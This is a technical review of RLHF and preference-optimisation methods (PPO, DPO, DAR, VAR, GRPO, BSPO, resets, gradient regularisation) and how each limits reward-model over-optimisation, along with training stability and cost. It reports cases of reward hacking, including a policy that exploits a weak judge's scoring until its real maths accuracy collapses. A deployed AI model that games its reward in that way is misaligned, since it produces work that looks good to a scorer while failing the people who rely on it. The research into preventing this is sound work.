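Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same but the proxy score rose, widening the gap between them. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also observed that PPO's restraint on each update slows the drift from the starting model, and that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why. If this holds, PPO's clip helps limit over-optimisation as well as keeping training stable, which is a reason to keep it.

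*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats these experiments as the closest empirical precedent for its work, and notes that they gave no explicit scaling law for the size of the preference dataset.

Direct losses have no separate reward model to exploit, but they produce similar curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula used for PPO fitted these curves well. When β was low, and so restrained the model only weakly, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

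IPO over-optimised least, and hardly at all at 6.9 billion parameters. The loss itself could be the reason, since it sets a fixed target for each preference pair. But IPO also stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and that may fully explain the result.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to pairwise losses leaving the policy free to shift probability to responses outside the data, which is also why a toy policy can drift to B when the only label compares C with A. In a small artificial task with one labelled pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. Among language models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the training accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. A length penalty did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

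### When a small KL divergence is no protection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which He and colleagues cite on reward hacking, concludes that regularising RLHF with KL divergence does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme ones are much more common than on a bell curve.

To see how this can happen, suppose that with probability 1/t², the reference policy writes a response that the reward model overrates by more than t. A new policy gives such responses a total probability of p and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. The last row of the table replaces 1/t² with a lighter tail, e^(−t).

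| Probability of an error above t | t | p | Rise in average score, at least about | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.08 |
| 1/t² | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| e^(−t) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |

In the second row, the policy answers as before 99.9% of the time, so its real quality has barely changed, but its score has risen by 1,000 with almost no increase in KL divergence. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare a response is, and with a heavy tail that logarithm grows far more slowly than the error. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every β, so neither Z(x) nor the optimum from which all these losses are derived exists.

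Real reward models give finite scores, so the failure can't be this extreme. Training also has to find the overrated responses, and those in the first row occur once in a million samples. But merging the penalty and the reward into one loss doesn't reduce the problem, because the penalty is the same. Changing the reward does, as in QRPO, which replaces reward scores with ranks and so removes the tail. DAR's cap on the weights is a partial defence.

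### DAR without its anchor

He and colleagues tested how much DAR depends on the starting model by varying α on the helpfulness task, with β fixed at 0.05. As α fell, scores rose and answers grew longer. At α = 0, where only the penalty for leaving the current policy remains, answers became needlessly long and 8% were unfinished, with no end-of-text marker.

Limiting each update is therefore not enough to prevent reward exploitation, even when the limit is part of the same objective as the reward. REBEL, OAPL and GVPO also keep each update close to a recent policy, so the result may apply to them too, although their losses differ from DAR's.

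The experiment doesn't show that a mixed reference protects better than a fixed one. With exact updates, DAR converges to the optimum of an ordinary KL-penalized objective with coefficient αβ, so lowering α at a fixed β also weakens the final pull towards the starting model. A plain KL penalty would probably show the same pattern as its coefficient approached zero. The paper's reward–KL plots don't settle the question either, because they measure DAR's distance mostly from the current policy.

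### Resetting the reference

A better test comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They study reference resets, in which training uses an ordinary KL penalty but replaces the reference with the current policy every few hundred steps. As in REBEL, each stage that reaches its optimum multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), so after k stages the policy is

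π_k = π_0 exp( k r/β ) / Z(x)

This is the optimum for a single stage with a coefficient of β/k.

The main experiment trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference labels, a separate reward model learned from them, and a variant of GRPO trained the policy against that reward model. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately with and without resets. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps with a fixed β of 0.06, which five stages at 0.3 should match. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar scores from the reward model, as the theory predicts, but the gold score was clearly higher with resets. (Six stages fit into 1,200 steps, so the exact match would be 0.05, but the difference is small.)

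The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

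Resets helped GRPO by 8 to 16 points on three of the four models. A smaller β does not explain this gain. In a plot of gold score against KL divergence from the starting model, the reset runs for Pythia 1B did better than runs with any fixed β the researchers tried. The researchers also kept the reference fixed and lowered β to β/i in stage i, which gives the same optimum as resets at the end of every stage. This schedule beat a constant β but fell short of resets.

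If both methods had reached their shared optimum, they would have produced the same policy and the same gold score. At least one must have stopped elsewhere, so the training path can change how much the policy exploits the reward model. This is the best evidence so far for DAR's idea that a moving reference can help for reasons other than a weaker penalty.

This evidence gives only limited support for DAR itself. Ackermann and colleagues found that longer stages between resets generally worked better, because the gradient shrinks only after the reward has levelled off. DAR moves its reference after every batch, so training never reaches that point. DPO gained almost nothing from resets, which also suggests that a moving reference doesn't help every loss.

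The benefit was less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preference labels and judged the results, which are Qwen2.5 models' win rates against reference answers.

| Restraint | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

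Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new reward models each time. The average win rate was 30.4% with the KL penalty and 30.6% with resets.

### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues explain the effect of resets by the shape of the reward around the trained policy. They argue that a reward model's mistakes often look like narrow peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large jump in its score. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, such a jump must be an error. A policy on a broad plateau should therefore receive more accurate scores than one on a narrow peak.

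Near a narrow peak the gradient is large, so training can avoid such places by penalising the gradient's size. The last row of the table above does this directly, with the objective

E[ r(x, y) ] − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply it, the software computes the gradient of the ordinary loss, moves the parameters a tiny distance along that gradient, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, multiplied by a constant, is the correction. There is no reference model and no penalty on distance.

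Gradient regularisation had its clearest success with a weak judge. Qwen2.5 models trained on school maths problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had the correct answers scored their solutions from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the larger policy learned to exploit the judge's scoring, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. The researchers did not tune β in this experiment, and they used a higher learning rate with gradient regularisation, so its 12-point lead is less certain than its success in preventing the collapse in accuracy.

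The theory behind gradient regularisation needs strong assumptions. The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete, and it does not cover a reward model that is wrong over a broad area. If a reward model favours long answers everywhere, for example, gradient regularisation could even lead the policy towards them. But the measured correlation fits the theory. Within each reset stage, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error fell together once the reward had levelled off.

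### Staying where the reward model has data

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) restrains the policy based on the reward model's training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in its training responses. If that output gives a token no probability, BSPO assigns the token the lowest possible value. It scores all other tokens as usual and trains the policy with PPO. A language model gives every token some probability, so in practice the rule needs a threshold.

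If labellers in the toy case had compared only A with B, BSPO would rule out C. The policy could then safely move to answering B every time, reaching a true quality of 1 at a KL divergence of 1.20. Under the ordinary objective, the policy reaches a true quality of only 0.27 at a divergence of 1.06, because it moves towards C, the overrated answer. But if C really deserved its score of 2, BSPO would rule out the best answer.

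Dai and colleagues tested whether a reward model is less accurate on responses with unsupported tokens. They compared responses from RLHF training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs whose responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that drop may occur because training selects for responses that the reward model overrates. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on.

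When a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model was trained against reward models of three sizes, the gold score kept rising with BSPO at every size. Most of the alternatives over-optimised, including a KL penalty, a cap on the reward and combinations of four reward models. BSPO also avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences from the initial policy, while runs with a KL penalty over-optimised at smaller ones. Whether a policy over-optimises thus seems to depend on the direction it moves as well as the distance.

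BSPO keeps PPO's clip and value model and puts its extra restraint on reward exploitation in the value function, so it isn't a unified objective. In offline weighted fine-tuning, the fixed dataset imposes a similar limit without an added mechanism. The evidence that this helps is weak, because the main VAR comparison scored responses with the same reward model used in training.

BSPO's limit does not correct errors within the data, so if labellers or the reward model favoured long answers there, that bias would remain. New labels can help with both these errors and unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, training in k stages with a new reward model for each should raise the final gold score by b d log k. Resetting the reference policy without new labels adds no information about what people want.

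### An experiment to separate the explanations

Protection against reward exploitation could come from staying near the starting model, from the path training takes, or from staying where the reward model has data. Most published comparisons change at least two of these at once. A better experiment would train models with several methods, each over a range of coefficients, using the same starting model, prompts, and reward model. It would measure KL(π || π_0) for every checkpoint on fresh samples. People, or a model not used to produce the training scores, would judge the answers.

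If distance alone explains the differences in quality, the methods should perform equally well at equal KL divergence, whereas DAR and resets should do better at that divergence if a moving reference has an advantage of its own. Repeating each run while barring the policy from using tokens the data doesn't support would test the role of the data. If the advantage then disappeared, the moving reference had probably helped by keeping the policy to tokens the data supports.

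KL divergence alone is a poor basis for comparing different algorithms, though. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same stage of over-optimisation, and some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality. The researchers should therefore also compare true quality at equal reward-model scores. On that measure, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak in true quality.

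A simpler test for DAR would use only one loss. With a fixed reward scale, α = 0.5 and β = 0.5 lead to the same optimum as α = 1 and β = 0.25, but the second setting keeps the reference fixed at π_0. Halving β also halves the advantage at which the cap on the weights takes effect, so keeping that threshold the same would require raising the cap from 20 to 400. If the fixed-reference run did as well at the same distance from π_0, the moving reference would not explain the result.

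## What makes updates stable

Du and colleagues (VAR) and He and colleagues (DAR) both attribute stable training partly to the supervised form of their losses, in which every weight is positive. One argument is that a negative weight on a log-probability can drive the loss down without limit. The other is that weighted fine-tuning is supervised learning and so avoids the instability of reinforcement learning. The first argument is sound for fixed datasets, although other remedies exist. The second mostly fails when the policy trains on its own fresh responses.

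### Negative weights on fixed data

A response with weight w adds −w log π to the loss. If w is negative, this term falls without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. In the toy case, weighting samples from the reference by their advantages (−0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) gives

L = 0.3 log π(A) − 0.15 log π(B) − 0.15 log π(C)

The loss starts at 0.37. If B and C split the remaining probability equally, the loss falls to −1.17 when A's probability is 1% and to −2.56 when it is 0.01%. The loss has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely.

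*RIFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes this as a gradient explosion, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability π is −w/π, which becomes infinite as π approaches zero. But training changes probabilities only indirectly, through the model's parameters. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible token, and the probabilities are computed from these logits. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti et al., 2026) notes that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so it can never exceed 2.

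The gradient at the logits stays bounded, and it shrinks to zero as training raises a good token's probability towards 1. But when training lowers a bad token's probability towards 0, the gradient rises to its maximum size and stays there. Since all responses share parameters, continuing to lower the probability of a response that is already very rare can damage the others.

### Limiting the push

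PPO limits this pressure in two ways. Its loss uses the probability ratio ρ instead of a logarithm, so a bad response's term cannot fall below zero. The clip also removes any further gain once ρ drops below 1 − ε. However, the clip does not apply to a bad token that has become more likely. If its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05 since sampling, ρ is 50, which multiplies the token's gradient by 50. The resulting step is in the right direction but may be far too large.

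A KL penalty can also help, but its direction matters. The usual RLHF penalty, KL(π || π_ref), stays finite as A disappears, so it cannot offset a loss that falls without limit. The reverse order can. If the data come from the reference policy, then

KL(π_ref || π) = constant − E[ log π(y|x) ]

Adding λ times this penalty to the loss is therefore the same as adding λ to every weight. The table shows the effect on the toy advantages.

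| λ | Weights of A, B and C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | none; A's probability keeps falling |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| 4.5 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 |

On fixed data, a loss with positive weights can be identical to one with signed weights and a strong enough pull towards the data. Squared losses such as A*-PO's also have signed weights, but they still have a minimum because the penalty grows with the square of the log-ratio.

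RIFT (reward informed fine-tuning) keeps the loss −r log π for responses with a positive reward r and replaces it with −r π for the rest. With r = −0.2, a bad response adds between 0 and 0.2 to the loss, and the gradient shrinks as the response's probability π falls. Apart from a constant factor, this is PPO's unclipped term for a bad response.

To test RIFT, Liu and colleagues had each model write eight answers to each of 3,000 maths problems. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers received −0.2. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

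| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on correct answers | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |

These results don't show that the linear term prevented a collapse, because the main comparisons leave out the unbounded loss. The baselines were also at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning on correct answers used a learning rate five times RIFT's. The DPO pairs matched each model answer with the dataset's solution and preferred the model's answer whenever it was correct, so many pairs trained the model to avoid a good solution.

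The printed formula also uses the probability of the whole response. If a bad 500-token answer has an average probability of 0.9 per token, its total probability is about 10^−23, and its gradient is practically zero. A token-by-token version would avoid this. If the software follows the printed formula, bad answers contributed almost nothing to RIFT's training. That would fit the finding that changing their reward from −0.2 to −0.8 moved average accuracy only from 37.5% to 37.2%.

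### Damping rejected responses

DPO trains the model to make rejected responses less likely, but its gradient weight shrinks as the margin between preferred and rejected responses grows. GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, further reduces the penalty on some rejected tokens. A rejected answer may contain correct calculations or useful phrasing, and penalising those parts can harm the preferred answer. GAW-PO compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of preferred responses. The more closely they align, the less it penalises the token.

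When trained on preference pairs from a dataset of about 209,000, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 0.97 points higher with GAW-PO than with DPO on average across 11 benchmarks, and 0.65 points higher than with the best competing method. The result most relevant to stability is that DPO's performance fell sharply at lower values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference, while GAW-PO's kept improving.

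GAW-PO's formula limits token weights to between 0.27 and 0.73, which weakens the penalty on every rejected token. The comparison with DPO therefore measures the combined effect of a weaker overall penalty and the choice of which tokens to protect. The weaker penalty could help by itself. If the only label marks C as better than A, DPO has the same loss, 0.127, for the optimal policy and for one that mostly answers B. Halving the rejected response's log-ratio raises these losses to 0.18 and 0.49, because lowering A's probability can no longer fully make up for lowering C's.

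Negative updates can also be useful, and their role may change during training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the answers a model gave at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint they examined, they measured whether the positive and negative parts of the gradient would make those answers more likely.

In DPO runs on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the positive part of the update produced most of the change on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from another helpfulness dataset, the negative part first moved the model away from its final answers and later towards them, while the positive part did the opposite. In PPO and GRPO, negative updates opposed the positive ones throughout, which may help keep the model's answers varied.

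A final answer may be poor, so moving away from it isn't necessarily harmful. Varying the strength of negative updates during training also reportedly improved results on preferences, reasoning and tool use, which is some evidence against removing those updates altogether.

### Why fresh samples change the argument

When the current policy writes the responses, adding the same constant to every weight has no effect on the average gradient. The average gradient of the log-probability is zero:

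E[ ∇log π(y|x) ] = Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. For any constant b,

E[ (w − b) ∇log π ] = E[ w ∇log π ]

This is the standard reason REINFORCE can subtract a baseline. Applying it to DAR gives a result that He and colleagues do not derive. At the start of each round, π_θ equals π_t, so DAR's gradient step is exactly a policy-gradient step with each response's DAR weight as its reward.

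The weights are all positive, but subtracting their average makes some of them negative without changing the expected update. The table shows the weights after this subtraction for the second round of the toy case, where α = 0.5, β = 1 and the average weight is 0.93.

| Response | Current probability | DAR weight | Weight minus average | Next probability, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.279 | 0.51 | −0.42 | 0.152 |
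| B | 0.379 | 0.83 | −0.09 | 0.340 |
| C | 0.343 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.508 |

In DAR, a response with a positive weight can still become less likely if its weight is below average. With the settings of DAR's main experiment, about 44% of responses have the maximum weight of 20 and another 44% have a weight near zero. The average is about 9, so on fresh samples DAR acts roughly like reinforcement learning with a reward of +11 for good responses and −9 for bad ones. This calculation leaves out the regularization weight.

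The two forms have the same average gradient, but the positive weights make it noisier. In the toy round above, the gradient for C's logit averages 0.15 either way, but its standard deviation for a single sample is 0.54 with DAR's weights and 0.11 after subtracting the average weight. The positive weights would therefore need about 24 times as many samples to reach the same precision. The noise persists even at the optimum, where all the weights are 0.59. Subtracting the average would make every update there zero, but without that step each update still raises the probability of the sampled response.

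Training on fresh samples with positive weights is still reinforcement learning, and its gradient is no less noisy. Any gain in stability must come from the shape of the weights, the cap on them, or how the loss handles responses from an older policy.

### DAR against DAO and Dual-PPO

He and colleagues tested the supervised form by comparing DAR with dual-regularized advantage optimization (DAO). DAO starts from the same objective but applies a REINFORCE-style gradient to it. The weight on ∇log π_θ is

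A(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / ( π_0(y|x)^α π_t(y|x)^(1−α) ) )

and can be negative. DAO's reward collapsed during training, while DAR's stayed steady and ended higher. He and colleagues conclude that turning the objective into a regression problem is crucial to DAR's success.

DAO used the same settings as DAR apart from the cap, so the comparison isolates more than most. But three things still change at once, because DAO allows negative weights, replaces the exponential with a linear function and removes the cap. The shared settings may also suit DAO badly. At β = 0.05, the penalty cancels an advantage of −1 only when a response has become e^20, or about 500 million, times less likely than under the mixed reference. DAO's negative weights therefore had little restraining them, and its collapse is weak evidence about how signed weights behave when they are effectively restrained.

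RLOO and GRPO also use negative weights, and neither collapsed in the main experiments. With the first set of models, their margins of error across seeds were about 1 point or less, similar to DAR's. With the newer models, DAR was steadier, with margins of at most 0.6 points, compared with up to 1.7 for the other two. DAR does seem stable, but the sign of its weights may not be the reason.

Dual-PPO, which adds the second KL penalty to PPO, varied much more between seeds than DAR. He et al. attribute this to its reliance on accurate predictions from a value model. Dual-PPO's learning rate was also three times DAR's, so the result doesn't separate the effects of positive and negative weights either.

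Reversing the direction of Dual-PPO's second penalty, to KL(π_t || π_θ), gave steadier learning curves but a lower final reward. This version pulls the policy towards everything that the sampling policy would write, and He and colleagues think it discourages exploration. On fixed data, adding a constant to every weight creates the same kind of pull, so it may bring a similar trade-off.

To test directly whether positive weights explain DAR's success, one could run it twice with the same cap, subtracting the batch's average weight in one run so that some weights become negative. The average gradient on fresh samples would barely change, because those samples come from the policy itself. If the run with negative weights were just as stable, positive weights could not explain DAR's success.

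### Responses from an older policy

The zero-mean result no longer applies when an older policy, μ, generated the responses. The average of ∇log π_θ over those responses is then the direction that makes π_θ more like μ. Adding a constant to every response's weight therefore moves π_θ towards μ, and subtracting too large a constant moves it away.

This matters little within one round of DAR. The policy generates 512 responses and is updated four times on 128 responses each, so the data are never more than three updates old. It matters more when training makes many passes over the same responses. The best theoretical argument for positive weights is that they then give the loss a definite target, the data distribution multiplied by the weights, while signed weights have no such target without a ratio or penalty.

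*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) calls an update consistent if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged even on data from another policy. The paper proves that, within a broad class of policy-gradient updates, consistency requires one of two conditions.

The first approach is to multiply each response's gradient by its whole-sequence importance weight, π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x). This restores the on-policy average but can be extremely noisy. If the token ratios are independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the variance of their product is 0.27 for 24 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens.

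The second way to keep updates stable is to use a KL penalty with the right baseline. At the optimum, every response has the same reward after the penalty, which is 0.77 in the toy case at β = 1. Subtracting 0.77 makes every weight zero, regardless of where the responses came from. If a dataset contained 5% A, 5% B and 90% C, and the software instead subtracted the average raw reward of 1.85, every weight would be −1.08 at the optimum. Training would then push the policy away from the optimum, mainly by making C less likely.

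The group average of the penalised rewards works as a baseline because it is also 0.77 at the optimum. GVPO weights each response by its penalised reward minus this average. Cao and colleagues show that the update minimises the variance of the penalised reward among responses to the same prompt, so it has a well-defined loss even though half the weights may be negative.

They also find that setting the baseline slightly too low can help. Lowering it by a small constant raises every weight and adds ordinary fine-tuning on the older policy's responses, much as OAPL's low estimates of V* do. Their guarantee otherwise requires data that cover every policy training might produce, but with this shift, the result is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The shift the theorem requires shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the dataset grows. The proofs also assume bounded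 log-ratios and a suitable set of candidate policies, so a developer can't use them to determine how large the shift should be in practice.

### When clipping favours the wrong updates

PPO and GRPO usually use token ratios instead of whole-sequence weights, and rely on clipping to limit the resulting error. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping became less reliable as the data got older. GRPO was stable when trained on responses from the current policy. When it was trained on older responses, the model's answers quickly became less varied, its gradients grew, and training sometimes collapsed.

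One paper identifies two causes of unstable updates. First, most tokens had negative advantages, partly because the model failed often early in training and wrote longer answers to hard questions, so negative updates dominated the loss. Second, the fixed clip limits rare tokens more tightly in absolute terms. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage can rise from a probability of 0.01 only to 0.012 before clipping, while one at 0.6 can reach 0.72. Clipping these rare tokens removes updates that would have kept the policy's answers varied.

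Changing each limit separately supported this explanation. Raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of variety. Lowering the lower limit, which lets training reduce the probability of rare bad tokens further, hurt performance and sped up the loss of variety.

BAPO adjusts its clipping limits for each update. It raises the upper limit to admit more good tokens, then raises the lower limit to exclude more bad ones, until good tokens contribute a chosen share of the loss. BAPO beat both GRPO and a version with only a higher upper limit at different levels of data staleness. The tests used maths problems with checkable answers. Boosting responses that appear good might be riskier with a noisy reward model. BAPO is an example of stabilising training by balancing negative updates against positive ones instead of removing them all.

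### Drift with positive weights

A policy can collapse even when all the weights are positive. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), a method for learning from demonstrations, weights each demonstration by the probability the current policy gives it. Demonstrations that are already likely get more weight, so training makes them even more likely.

In the toy case with samples from the reference, A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.78 after one exact fit and 0.89 after two, and it continues towards 1. C's falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and then to 0.004. Every weight is positive throughout. (This example treats all three responses as demonstrations, and their rewards play no part.)

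*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (ASFT; Zhu, Su et al., 2025) found the same kind of drift in language models. As the weights concentrate on fewer examples, the effective amount of data falls and the updates become noisier. ASFT adds a small penalty, KL(π_base || π_θ), to keep the policy close to the base model. The table shows average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples, with Llama 2 7B for medical questions and Qwen2.5 7B for maths.

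| Method | Medical questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning with the KL penalty | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 28.8% |

On the medical questions, DFT drifted far from the base model and scored below it, while ASFT stayed close and improved by more than 10 points. ASFT's anchor mattered much less in maths, and with 30,000 maths examples DFT was slightly ahead, at 27.7% to 27.2%. DFT's weights come from the policy instead of a reward, so the result doesn't apply directly to VAR or DAR, but it shows that a supervised loss with positive weights can need a separate restraint on drift.

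### The cost of exponential weights

Exponential weights bring an instability of their own, because a few responses can dominate a batch and so reduce the effective sample size. If standardised advantages follow a bell curve, the effective share of a large sample under weights of exp(A/β) is

exp( −1/β² )

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces it from 37% to 1.8%. The table also includes the effect of DAR's cap of 20, ignoring the regularization weight.

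| β | Effective size of 100 responses, no cap | With a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 29 |
| 0.05 | practically 0 | 47 |

DAR's main experiment uses β = 0.05. At that setting, without a cap on the weights, the best response in a batch would be almost the only one that affected the update. The cap prevents this by giving almost all above-average responses the same weight. He and colleagues found that a cap of 20 worked best among the thresholds they tried.

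## What the methods cost and what controlled comparisons show

The resources a training method needs depend on more than its loss function. Every loaded model takes up memory, every new response takes time to generate and score, and people have to label data and tune settings. VAR and DAR both use a weighted fine-tuning loss, but VAR removes more of PPO's work. DAR drops PPO's value model, but in each round it still samples responses, scores them and computes their probabilities under the starting model. VAR drops both the value model and the sampling, and it does its scoring before training starts.

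| Method | Models used during training | New responses per prompt | Reward scores per prompt | Main settings besides the learning rate | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model, reference, reward model | Usually 1 | 1 per response | β, ε, passes over each batch, value-model settings | Prompts, comparisons for the reward model |
| GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model or checker | A group (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) | 1 per response | β, ε, group size | Prompts, comparisons or checkable answers |
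| DPO | Policy, reference | None | None | β | Labelled pairs |
| VAR | Policy, reference | None | 8, before training | β, batch size | Prompts with responses, a reward model |
| DAR | Policy, reference, reward model or judge | 4 | 4 | α, β, cap on weights, group size | Prompts, a reward model or judge |
| REBEL | Policy, reward model, reference if there is a KL penalty | 1 or 2 | 2 | β, updates per round | Prompts, a reward model |
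| A*-PO | Policy, reference, checker | 1, after 8 from the reference | 1, after 8 in advance | Two values of β, number of reference samples | Prompts with checkable answers |

DPO is the only method here that needs no reward model, judge or checker, but it needs a labelled pair of responses for every training prompt.

### Memory

By a common rule of thumb, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser states, while a frozen model takes 2. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 112 gigabytes in training and 14 when frozen. If all the models are that size, PPO needs about 252 gigabytes, GRPO and DAR 140, DPO and VAR 126, and plain fine-tuning 112. Most of the saving comes from dropping the value model, which PPO trains alongside the policy.

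A large judge can reverse that saving. In DAR's main experiment, the judge had 72 billion parameters, so its weights alone would take 144 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, more than the policy and the reference combined.

Measured differences between methods can be smaller than this estimate suggests. Brantley and colleagues measured peak memory during gradient computation on four H100 processors. With 7-billion-parameter models, PPO used 93% of the available memory and GRPO 78%, but at 1.5 billion parameters the two were within half a percentage point of each other. REBEL used the most memory at every size because it processes two responses together. Brantley and colleagues claim a memory saving of over 30% for A*-PO, but on competition mathematics it saved that much only against REBEL at the two smaller sizes, and it saved less than 2% against GRPO.

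Du and colleagues measured 31 gigabytes of memory per processor for plain fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 3B, 39 for DPO and 38 for VAR. The extra 7 or 8 gigabytes are roughly the size of one frozen copy of the model.

*LLM Alignment Through Successive Policy Re-weighting (SPR)* claims to match the peak memory of plain fine-tuning. Its method improves the policy by supervised learning, giving more weight to actions that performed well, and can use both existing data and new samples. It loads one model at each update, whereas standard RLHF loads four at once. Matching peak memory does not mean matching total work, since any reward model still has to run at some point and loading models in turn takes time.

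### What the timings leave out

On Qwen2.5 3B, one pass through the training data took 42 minutes with VAR and 2 hours 54 minutes with GRPO, which is 4.1 times as long. On Llama 3.2 3B, it took 37 minutes with VAR and 3 hours 8 minutes with GRPO, which is 5.1 times as long. Du and colleagues' headline claim of "over 5×" therefore holds only for the Llama model.

The VAR times exclude reward-model scoring. About 8,500 examples with eight scores each require about 68,000 scores, the same number GRPO would need for one pass with eight responses per prompt. But VAR can reuse its scores in later passes and doesn't have to generate the responses. The times also exclude the work of writing the responses in the dataset. Du and colleagues don't give GRPO's group size, which largely determines how long GRPO takes.

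They also timed plain fine-tuning and DPO on the Llama model, at 28 and 32 minutes. The differences should be much larger, based on a rough count of the computation. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so plain fine-tuning needs the equivalent of three forward passes per example. DPO needs eight, because two responses go through both the policy and the reference. VAR needs eleven if the reference computes the probability of all eight responses in the batch for every prompt. DPO should then take 2.7 times as long as plain fine-tuning and VAR 3.7 times, but the measured ratios are 1.1 and 1.3. Fixed overheads probably took up much of each run, so the gaps could be wider on a more efficient system. VAR's software may also make fewer reference passes than its formula requires.

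Brantley and colleagues' timings are more complete, because A*-PO's total includes its offline stage. The table shows hours of training on competition mathematics.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.8 | 13.6 | 20.5 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 18.3 | 20.2 |
| REBEL | 10.3 | 12.9 | 14.7 |
| A*-PO | 6.9 | 8.8 | 11.0 |

At 7 billion parameters, A*-PO was nearly twice as fast as PPO and GRPO and a third faster than REBEL. In the experiment with long chains of reasoning, it took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, while REBEL ran out of memory. In a test on the 3-billion-parameter model, dropping the problems that the reference model failed on all eight attempts cut A*-PO's training time by another 28% without hurting accuracy. The main results don't use this shortcut.

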